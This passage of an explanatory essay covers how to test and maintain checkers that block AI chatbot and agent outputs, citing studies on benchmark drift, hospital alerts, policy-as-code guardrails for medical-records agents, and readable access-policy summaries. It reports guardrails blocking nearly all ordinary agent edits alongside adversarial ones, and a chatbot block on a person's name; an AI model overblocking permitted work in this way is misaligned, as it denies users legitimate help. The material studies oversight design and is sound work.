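Checkers can also depend on details that nobody thinks of as facts. OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that use computers, checked some answers by looking for particular elements on real websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, lowering one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. They recommend freezing a benchmark's environment at release. That wouldn't work for a shop's checker, which has to follow the current policy.

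A rule can break even when the facts behind it haven't changed. In their 2018 collection of hospital cases, Wright and colleagues found that alerts could also break when staff moved them from one computing environment to another. It is therefore safest to rerun every rule's tests after any edit, upgrade or move. A test with an invented two-year-old patient would have caught the damage to Boston's lead-test rule.

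In *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts*, Wright, Ash and colleagues (2018) used expert opinion to identify 47 practices for developing, testing, introducing and maintaining hospital alerts. They describe the full list as an ideal, since not every organization has the money and staff for all of it. Monitoring how often each rule fires, as the hospitals in Boston and Oregon did, can reveal some failures that tests miss.

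### Trying a change before it takes effect

Before a new rule starts blocking answers, a developer can run it on recent answers and record its verdicts without acting on them. For example, if the refund limit changes from 30 days to 14, only verdicts on refunds promised for days 15 to 30 should change. If any others change, the edit had an unintended effect.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tested rules for medical-records agents this way. They used language models to turn written policies into rules that a program could enforce, and labeled each rule with its source. Automatic checks looked for conflicting rules and rules that had no effect. Such a check might have caught the empty clauses in Boston's lead-test rule. The researchers then replayed recorded runs through the rules and counted how often each one fired.

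The rules blocked every adversarial run in which an agent tried to change a record, but they also blocked 94% to 100% of the ordinary runs that included an attempted change, depending on the setup. The adversarial result therefore shows little about whether the rules can tell harmful changes from ordinary ones. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and ask for confirmation before changing anything. The original benchmark had no safety policy, so agents had little reason to follow those steps. With the rules in force, agents might learn to ask first and then succeed, or they might be unable to do their jobs. A replay can't show which would happen, because the recorded agents never had a chance to respond to a rejection.

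Mondl and colleagues set their system to block actions if the checker itself fails. They also warn that overly strict rules can lead developers to turn the protection off. A small trial with real users can show whether a rule is likely to cause this before it applies to everyone.

### Helping people review the rules

Someone who knows the policy also needs to review changes to a checker, and that person may not be able to read the code. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) tested whether a readable summary helps. They studied access-control policies, the rules that determine who can open or change files in a cloud service. These rules can interact, so a small edit may expose far more than its author intended.

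Their tool first produces an exact description of the files a policy makes available. For a short policy about song files, this description ran to more than 4,000 characters, and a language model shortened it to one line covering two groups of files. A program then measured how closely the short version matched the exact one, with instructions to use the exact version if the match was too poor. This safeguard is necessary because, for 27 of 546 Amazon policies, the model's short version had almost nothing in common with the exact description.

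The researchers asked 41 students and software engineers to answer questions about policies, first from the raw text and then with the tool.

| Task | Correct from the raw text | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Give an example of access outside one folder | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| List the access that a change added | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
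| List the access that a change removed | 16 of 41 (39%) | 38 of 41 (93%) |

In the last two tasks, the correct answer was "nothing", because the old and new policies had the same effect despite their different wording. Many participants reading the raw text reported changes that did not exist.

Everyone saw the raw text first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same policies twice. The researchers estimated this effect from the second task, where six of the 12 people who had been wrong got it right with the tool. If repetition alone corrected half of the mistakes in the hardest task, 28 or 29 people would have been right the second time. In fact 38 were, so the tool probably accounts for some of the rise from 39% to 93%, but not all of it.

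The study tested whether people understood what a policy allowed, not whether they knew what it should allow. A summary of the refund checker might read "accepts refund promises up to 14 days after purchase". The returns manager would probably notice the word "purchase", but a programmer who believed that the period starts at purchase would approve the summary.

### Letting people challenge a rejection

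Customers and staff also need a way to challenge rejections. The refund shop could add a button that sends the chatbot's blocked answer to an employee, along with the rule that blocked it and the date the rule used. The employee can help the customer immediately, and the programmer can add the case to the tests if the rejection was wrong. A way to appeal might also have brought ChatGPT's block on Zittrain's name to the right team sooner.

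People can appeal only if they know a checker has blocked something, so the chatbot has to tell them. Appeals also reveal very few false acceptances. A customer who receives an overly generous refund promise has no reason to complain until the shop refuses to honor it, so the shop still needs to audit the answers its checker accepts.
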